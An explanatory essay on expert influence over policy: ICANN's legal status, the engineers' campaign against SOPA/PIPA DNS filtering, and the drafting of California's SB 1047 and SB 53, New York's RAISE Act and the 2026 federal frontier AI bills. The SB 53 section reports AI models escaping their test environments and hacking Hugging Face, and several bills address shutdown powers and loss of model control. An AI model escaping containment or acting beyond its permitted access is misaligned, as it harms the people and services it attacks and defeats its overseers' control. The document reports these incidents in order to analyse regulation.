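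### Froomkin's objection

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and defend the result in court. Froomkin argued that the Commerce Department had used ICANN to escape these duties. He reasoned that if the department could still overrule ICANN, then ICANN's policies were the department's own, and the department had made them illegally. If it could not overrule ICANN, it had given public power to a private group, which the Supreme Court had condemned in two cases in the 1930s. Congress had never voted on any of this, so courts had no statute to interpret.

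Decent evidence supports the first possibility. The department could end the relationship on 120 days' notice, and ICANN depended on it for control of the root. In 1999 ICANN proposed charging $1 a year for each domain name, but dropped the fee after the department objected. ICANN had also done things that look like regulation. It required anyone with a name in .com, .org or .net to agree to arbitration if a trademark owner anywhere in the world complained, and the complainant chose the arbitration provider from ICANN's list.

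Officials and ICANN's supporters mainly replied that ICANN was a private corporation, so the rules for agencies did not apply, and that it only coordinated technical matters, for which the government had long relied on private standard-setters. The second argument is sound for a list of protocol numbers but much less convincing for compulsory arbitration over who may keep a name, which no technical standard requires.

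GAO gave the official reply in July 2000. It found that the White Paper was a policy statement that needed no formal comment process, and that the department had not created ICANN, so a law restricting government corporations did not apply. Froomkin mostly agreed on that last point and called the manoeuvre a successful "end-run". GAO reported that the department had not chosen any board members, while Froomkin wrote that Magaziner had helped recruit Dyson. Both can be true, because Magaziner worked for the White House, not the department. GAO mainly examined how ICANN was created and whether its agreements were lawful. It did not decide whether ICANN's later policies amounted to government rules, which was Froomkin's main complaint.

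Froomkin himself raised a harder problem for his argument. The government did not own most of the system, and its control lasted only as long as other operators chose to copy its file. If that control came from their habit of copying the file, it is less obvious that the department had public power to give away. His practical answer was that a revolt was very unlikely, because seven of the 12 other root servers belonged to the government or its contractors.

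In a 1999 e-mail to Froomkin, which Barry Shein later reposted to network operators, Sims complained that Froomkin's analysis "leaves a lot to be desired". Sims and a colleague, Cynthia Bauerly, followed with an article. In *Form and Substance in Cyberspace*, Froomkin (2002) stood by the dilemma and proposed that ICANN give up policy and confine itself to technical coordination. Froomkin and Lemley (2001) had meanwhile pointed out that a truly private body that controlled a market would be subject to antitrust law.

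No court struck down the arrangement. ICANN borrowed some of the engineers' prestige by describing its own process as consensus. CircleID's *Interview With Michael Froomkin* quotes his remark that claiming kinship with the IETF is "a way of claiming legitimacy", and that not everyone who does so is entitled to. Froomkin objected that ICANN gave companies several overlapping votes and individual domain name owners none, though he did not think consensus was hopeless where a lot of money was at stake.

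### Who ICANN answers to

The department had hoped to finish the transition by September 2000. According to GAO's testimony at a Senate hearing, it extended the memorandum twice, to September 2002. It then renewed its oversight in various forms for 14 more years. In 2000 ICANN let Internet users elect five directors in a worldwide online vote. Two years later it abolished these elections and had a nominating committee choose the directors instead.

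The best test of Froomkin's first claim came in 2005, when ICANN gave preliminary approval to .xxx, a domain for pornography. Conservative groups wrote thousands of letters to the Commerce Department, which asked ICANN to delay. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007, lost before an independent review panel in 2010 and approved it in 2011. The department had never issued an order, so a court had nothing to review. Other governments had lobbied too, and ICANN may have rejected the domain for more than one reason.

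By 2016 the department's routine role was small. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2016) describes how changes were made. The operator of a top-level domain sent a requested change to ICANN, which checked it and passed it on. The department confirmed that ICANN had followed its own procedures, without judging the content of the change, and then authorised Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, to edit the file.

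In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, the department announced that it would give up this role if the Internet community produced an acceptable replacement, but it ruled out a plan led by governments. Lawfare's *Legal Limits on the Transfer of Control to ICANN* examined whether the handover was lawful, because GAO had been unable to determine this in 2000. In *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns*, Steve Crocker, an early Internet engineer who chaired ICANN's board, answered two economists who agreed that ICANN had made "no major missteps" but feared the loss of outside supervision.

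Engineers, companies, governments and user groups spent two years on the plan. They wrote new bylaws that let them jointly reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors, and that made the decisions of independent review panels binding. Senator Ted Cruz then argued that the president was giving away government property without the consent of Congress, as Domain Name Wire (2016) reported. GAO concluded that the root file and the domain name system were probably not government property, because nobody had an exclusive right to them. It added that Congress could still act if it wanted direct American control. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. This largely resolved Froomkin's dilemma, since the department no longer had a role to hide or delegate.

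The new checks have had less effect than California's older power to supervise charities incorporated there, including ICANN. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry for .org to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion, and non-profit organisations protested. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to.

The 2025 dispute was over Internet addresses, which five regional registries hand out. The registry for Africa, AFRINIC, is a company in Mauritius. It had tried to take back millions of addresses from a customer, which responded with many lawsuits. AFRINIC lost its working board, and a court appointed a receiver. The receiver's election for a new board collapsed in June 2025 over questionable proxy votes. ICANN protested and threatened to review AFRINIC's standing, but it had no power to run the election, and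 its rules covered how to recognise a registry but not how to withdraw recognition. A second vote in September produced a board, while the five registries were still drafting rules for withdrawal. That December, in a 20-year review of Internet policy, governments at the United Nations made the UN's advisory Internet Governance Forum permanent and left ICANN's functions with ICANN.

### Engineers against a bill

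Engineers also influenced legislation by opposing it. The PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), introduced in the Senate in May 2011, was aimed at foreign websites that sold pirated films and counterfeit goods. It would have let courts order American Internet providers to stop their resolvers from returning a site's address and to show users a government notice instead. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), introduced in the House that October, contained similar powers.

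That May five specialists published a technical paper on the filtering provisions. They were Crocker, who became ICANN's chair the following month, David Dagon, Dan Kaminsky, Danny McPherson and Paul Vixie, a principal author of the software that most resolvers used. They supported the enforcement of copyright and objected only to the method. They made four main claims:

- Filtering would not work, because a user could switch to a foreign resolver by changing one setting.
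- Users who switched would be less safe. An untrustworthy resolver could send them to a fake bank, and American providers would lose data that helped them find infected computers.
- Blocking a name could disable unrelated services that depended on it.
- Filtering conflicted with DNSSEC, a system that adds digital signatures to the answers resolvers receive. Engineers had put it into the root in 2010 after more than a decade of work. A computer that checked signatures could not tell a court-ordered substitute from a criminal's forgery.

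The DNSSEC claim was the strongest because it did not depend on how users behaved. Supporters of the bills replied that a provider could refuse to answer, and in December SOPA's sponsor dropped the requirement to redirect users. The engineers answered that software would have to treat a missing answer as a possible attack too, and might try another resolver. The claim about safety was weaker because it depended on large numbers of people evading the filter. If few did, the filter would have worked fairly well and done little harm. Providers already blocked some malicious names, and several European countries ordered similar blocking, without obvious damage to the Internet.

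The paper had little effect on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously that month, and only a hold by Senator Ron Wyden kept it from the floor. In November the House committee heard six witnesses on SOPA, none of them a network engineer. Two other opinions strengthened the technical case with officials. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, told Representative Zoe Lofgren that filtering was unlikely to be effective and would harm security. Stewart Baker, who had defended the Clipper chip as the NSA's chief lawyer, also agreed with the engineers about DNSSEC. On 15 December the House committee began to amend the bill, and some members joked that they needed to "bring in the nerds". The same day, 83 Internet engineers and inventors, including Vinton Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, published an open letter against both bills.

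The order of events in January 2012 helps separate the engineers' influence from the public's. On 12 January PIPA's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, offered to postpone the filtering provision for further study. The next day Representative Lamar Smith said he would remove filtering from SOPA. On 14 January the White House announced that it would not support a bill that tampered with the domain name system. All three came before the protest of 18 January, when Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day and Google collected about seven million signatures. The number of members of Congress publicly opposed to the bills rose from 31 to 101 in a day, according to the news organisation ProPublica. On 20 January the leaders of both chambers shelved the bills.

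So the engineers probably deserve much of the credit for removing the filtering, and the protest for stopping the rest of the bills, which included orders against search engines, advertisers and payment companies. The engineers share the credit for removing the filtering, since technology companies had been lobbying for months and opponents had organised a smaller online protest in November. But those groups disliked many parts of the bills, and the sponsors gave up the one part that the engineers had singled out.

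Blocking has since spread elsewhere, and the engineers' prediction about evasion has proved more accurate than their warnings about safety. So many people now use public resolvers that copyright owners have targeted those too. In 2024 a French court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block piracy sites on their resolvers, and Cisco withdrew its service from France. In January 2026 Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing to filter its resolver. In the United States Lofgren, who had led the opposition to SOPA in the House, introduced a site-blocking bill in January 2025. It would cover the largest public resolvers as well as Internet providers, and would let each company choose how to block sites.

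## Who wrote the first state laws on AI safety?

A decade after engineers opposed SOPA, specialists who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe helped Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, write California's SB 1047. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, convened his own experts, and a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. All three concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to train.

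### From the salons to a bill

In 2023 Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, quotes the *New York Times* on this. It also reports that somebody asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office.

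That September Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states aims and leaves the detailed rules for later. His press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, proposed that AI companies test their most advanced models for safety risks, tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found, and face strong liability for foreseeable damage.

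Wiener then looked for organisations that could turn this into detailed legislation, according to Nathan Calvin, whose August 2024 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours is the fullest account by a participant. Three organisations became outside sponsors. Calvin was a lawyer for one of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks. The others were Encode Justice, a youth movement founded by teenagers, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely. Astral Codex Ten credits that group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups, which became part of the bill.

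### What the first version required

As of 20 March 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or likely to perform as well as one that was, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Wiener's office estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that training on this scale would cost more than $100 million, and said that no existing system was that large.

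Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". The main examples were helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage. Another was the model itself causing that much damage through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

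A developer that could rule these out had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and test the model after training. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, issue standards and accredit auditors. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

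Developers would have had to follow "covered guidance", defined to include safety standards generally recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector". Groups like the sponsors could therefore have influenced the law's requirements after it passed, without another vote. The division would also have advised legislators on AI bills when asked, which might have reduced their need for outside drafters.

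### Who drafted it

Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and a prominent critic of the bill, called Hendrycks its "intellectual driving force" in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* and wrote that Hendrycks's organisation had drafted it "in all but name". Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that Wiener was deeply involved in the details and wanted to be sure he agreed with the approach.

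The two accounts are closer than their tone suggests. Both say the sponsors supplied the technical provisions, but they differ on how much Wiener decided. Ball cites no draft or memo. His best evidence is Calvin's remark that the Action Fund was set up after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, who wanted an organisation that could work directly on policy. But this suggests that Wiener sought out the experts. Calvin also places SB 294, which already covered testing, disclosure and liability, before the sponsors' work. However, Calvin had a reason to present Wiener as in charge, and people with views similar to the sponsors' had been talking to Wiener before he introduced SB 294, so he may have chosen its aims from options they had written.

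The committee's analysis names Wiener as author and the three groups as co-sponsors, but does not say who wrote which parts. The bill's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and most of its definition of a computing cluster match President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Calvin said the bill's three categories of risk came from the same order. Authorship of the 1978 DNA bill was also hard to trace, because critics attributed its text to an outside group although part of it already existed in a government document. Without the working drafts, nobody outside the group can say who wrote each clause, but the sponsors most likely wrote most of the technical provisions, partly from a federal template, for a senator who had already settled the general aims.

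### The August amendments

By the summer, a second threshold limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The largest changes came on 15 August 2024. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with some of the reasons, but usually attributed requests to "stakeholders" rather than named companies.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest of these to identify. It had offered in writing to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and Calvin estimated that it got "a good fraction" of what it wanted. Anthropic doubted that California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator, and the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Calvin said the division was also removed because the state had a huge budget deficit and the bill was passing through the appropriations committee. Anthropic had also objected to penalties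 before any harm occurred. After the amendments, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Other requests came from startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to modify. Critics had claimed that the perjury clause would send startup founders to prison. Calvin thought this absurd, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill covered only very expensive models, but the clause was removed anyway. Another change exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model. Startups and larger companies both disliked a rule that required uniform public prices, and Wiener removed it. The bill's standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" against harm to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, though Calvin did not say who had asked for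 this.

A few amendments made the bill stricter. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and developers would have to publish their safety protocols, with redactions. The second change followed from abolishing the division, which left no office to receive the protocols in private. Publication later became the main requirement of SB 53.

The legislature sent the bill to the governor in much this form. The table compares it with the March text and with SB 53.

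| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
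| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down; a court could order it | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost | A share of training cost, only after harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no new liability for harm |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
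| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year | None |

### The charge that one network wrote it

Opponents argued that the bill came from a small group with the same beliefs and the same funders. Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism (EA), funded the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put great weight on the risk that AI could end humanity. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" about a list of supporting organisations, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

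Ball put the foundation's grants to the Center at nearly $10 million. He also argued that people who help write a law are well placed for jobs enforcing it. Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill had passed. He then announced that he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

The sponsors replied that the bill's substance came from the companies. Calvin said it would write into law promises on testing and cybersecurity that AI developers had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He also named supporters with no obvious link to effective altruism, including the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and two AI startups, Imbue and Notion.

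The first reply is fair for testing and cybersecurity, but the companies had not volunteered for a new regulator or for certificates under penalty of perjury. The list of supporters shows that the bill appealed to many people, but not who wrote it. Some supporters had their own reasons to back almost any limit on AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, was largely worried about AI copying its members' voices. Economic Security California Action is the sponsors' best answer, because it came from a different political tradition and obtained a section of the bill that had little to do with catastrophe. The funding charge is therefore well documented for the Center for AI Safety but much weaker for the sponsors as a group. Ball also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded housing campaigners who worked with Wiener, but that has little bearing on AI.

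Ball had a better argument about procedure. He noted that before the Senate in Washington proposed anything on AI, it had held forums with more than 150 people of differing views, which had made senators more cautious. In Sacramento, legislators relied on AI safety groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". That was probably true in 2023. By April 2024, though, a coalition of industry associations had registered its opposition with the Judiciary Committee, and critics obtained most of the changes made in August, although the sponsors had framed the text they were editing.

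Experts also disagreed, so legislators could not just defer to the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. LeCun dismissed many of the risks as science fiction. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote an article against the bill that the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi cited in her statement opposing it. Calvin said that Li had wrongly claimed the shutdown duty applied to open-source models. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, written from the supporters' side, points out that a lead investor in Li's startup was Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned loudest against the bill.

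### The governor's experts

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Google, Meta, OpenAI and eight of California's members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. The blog Astral Codex Ten described this objection as a pretext and blamed wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, but its account of the fight relied on anonymous supporters of the bill.

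On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers to help California write "workable guardrails". He named Li first. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing, with a team of mostly academics.

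The group reviewed published research and the companies' own safety reports, and compared AI with earlier cases such as the Internet and tobacco. It ran no experiments. It released a draft in March 2025, took comments, and published the final report on 17 June. The report did not endorse a particular bill. It called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies would manage the risks themselves and disclose how, while others checked their claims. It recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers who test models for flaws.

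Supporters of SB 1047 had expected little from a group led in part by one of the bill's best-known critics. But according to an extract in Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, the group's report found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks, and of a possible loss of human control, had grown since the March draft.

### How much of the report entered SB 53

Wiener had started SB 53 in early 2025 as a small bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he expanded the bill, and his office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. The version Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also protects some employees who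 disclose serious risks.

The law left out two of the group's recommendations, independent audits and special protection for outside researchers. The July version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

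Judging by the order of events, the sponsors deserve more of the credit for SB 53 than Newsom's expert working group, although he has since described the law as building on the group's report. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the August amendments added publication. The working group recommended, in general terms, most of what remained of SB 1047 without its liability, shutdown and audit provisions. Its main contribution was probably political, because it gave Newsom a reason to sign ideas he had vetoed. The threshold he had criticised hardly changed. SB 53 also starts at 10^26 operations, and its revenue test leaves smaller companies with even fewer duties.

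The drafting network also survived the veto. SB 53's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and a new organisation, the Secure AI Project. Calvin had moved to Encode, and Thomas Woodside, who had worked on SB 1047 at the Action Fund, co-founded the Secure AI Project. After the veto, Ball had urged supporters to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits, and they more or less did.

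### New York's RAISE Act

Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a data scientist before entering politics, so he needed less technical help than most legislators. Outside advice is harder to trace than in California, because New York has no equivalent of the official sponsors listed in California's committee analyses. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that Encode openly supported the bill. The bill also borrowed from California's SB 1047, which had used the term "safety and security protocols" for the documents RAISE required.

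The bill that passed on 12 June 2025 went further than SB 53 later did. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers could not foresee every use of their products.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December Hochul's office proposed replacing the original bill with text almost identical to SB 53. New York governors can do this through a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislators agree to pass a second bill that changes it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says that Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. The changes may reflect both her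 objection, in her approval message, that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and the millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies that the sponsors complained of in their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators had won some concessions. The agreed version covers companies with revenue above $500 million and drops the ban on releasing risky models. Government Technology reported that it cuts the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, far sooner than in California, and a new office will oversee them. Much of New York's law still uses wording that Wiener, his sponsors and Newsom's staff had negotiated in Sacramento. Encode had supported the text that Hochul deleted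 and had also sponsored the California text that replaced it.

### The first test of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers published their frameworks easily, since most already had something similar. The incident rule got its first serious test in July, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment, reached the Internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of this triggered the law's disclosure rules. The public knew about the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

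Wiener's office had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report, but the statute's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The drafters had not provided for a serious escape in which nobody was hurt, though they had considered models in internal use. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires companies to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks such use might create, and to state in each incident report whether internal use was involved.

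In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. Wiener has a point, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack probably qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed this. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation.

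On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies also had to consider mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom named a new group of experts within the week. On 18 November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so much of this will depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra, and on whether the federal government overrides state laws.

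Newsom had also signed two laws on auditing in September, shortly before his order to the agencies. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited, so SB 53 remains the only one of these laws that makes frontier developers disclose their safety practices.

Opinion on the transparency approach remains divided. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California and New York laws with a similar Illinois law, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Moses replies that companies write most of the disclosures and tend to understate the danger. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues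 defend the law as a way to gather evidence, but want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents.

That report's contributor notes suggest how small this field still is. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and two more have joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

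The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. The California Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first public report on 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

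## Who is shaping the federal AI safety bills?

Several of the groups that sponsored California's AI laws also pressed Congress for a federal one in 2026, but they faced more competition there. AI companies, a law institute, academics and two wealthy political funds were also trying to influence what would be the first national statute on frontier models. By early December, members had published four main proposals and senators were privately negotiating a fifth, but Congress had passed none. The origins of these proposals are harder to trace than those of SB 53, because a bill in Congress lists the members who sponsor it but not the outsiders who helped write it.

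### The June draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

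Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a law institute that works on AI risk, compared the draft with the state laws and found that some of its transparency provisions repeat SB 53 "almost verbatim" (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The sponsors therefore borrowed wording from a state law that their bill would have displaced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces other passages to earlier bipartisan bills. One of those bills would have given permanent legal status to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The June draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year and the power to write rules.

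The testing system has an academic origin. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, that she and colleagues at the group Fathom had developed this approach a decade earlier. She argued that government could not run the tests itself because nobody had yet invented adequate ones. She also argued that a licensed market would draw money and talent into a field that depended on a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and on whatever access they could negotiate. Hadfield was urging Congress to pass the bill, so her account is not neutral, but the draft uses her term and much of her design.

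Licensing matters because the companies would choose and pay their testers. Illinois law already requires audits but sets no detailed rules for auditors, and Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause clients the least trouble. A federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences. Bullock doubted that the Commerce Department would make this a priority, and found the draft unclear on what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate.

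### How preemption narrowed

Harvard wanted preemption in 1978 to escape stricter local rules on DNA research, and AI companies had much the same reason to want it in 2026. Republican leaders also wanted it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026) that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal that would have blocked most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. In the June draft, he accepted federal oversight and Trahan accepted preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to back a bill.

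Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, wrote a model federal statute that would preempt state rules on how developers design, train, test or release models but leave states their authority over how people use them. The June draft made a similar division. That is weak evidence of borrowing, since earlier federal preemption proposals had also spared general laws, and Bullock found no precedent in existing preemption statutes for the draft's key phrase, "specifically regulating".

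The new phrase caused trouble because nobody could be sure how a court would read it. Trahan's office said the phrase would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thought judges would probably not confine it to the frontier safety laws. He proposed that Congress preempt state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk and replace them with federal rules on the same subjects.

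On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the June draft, with a preemption clause close to that swap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not add new duties for developers in those three areas, but they could still protect children and regulate the use of AI. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a sponsor of the bill, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" but did not name any of them.

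Of the publicly known candidates, Bullock is the most likely source of the change, because he had proposed nearly the same terms a few weeks earlier. The sponsors also had political reasons to retreat. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had called the original clause a "generational mistake", and ARI was running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed the draft.

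### The power to stop a model

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined such a risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes such as a biological weapon. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

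No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This clause would have protected companies from a repeat of 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. It is not publicly known who proposed the clause.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

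### Anthropic's own bill

The best-documented case of a company supplying legislative text is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft leaked, and Politico published it on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), confirmed the draft and said it contained proposals the company had promoted since June.

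Under Anthropic's text, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, objected that the judge would not also have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law.

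Critics also found the testing provisions weak because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute concerned with AI auditing, said that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim said Anthropic's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. He attributed the weaknesses in the rest to the company trying to protect itself from the executive branch, a motive that fits the events of June.

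The leaked draft resembled the FRONTIER Act in places. Both gave evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and both set thresholds of about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, though those thresholds also match California's law.

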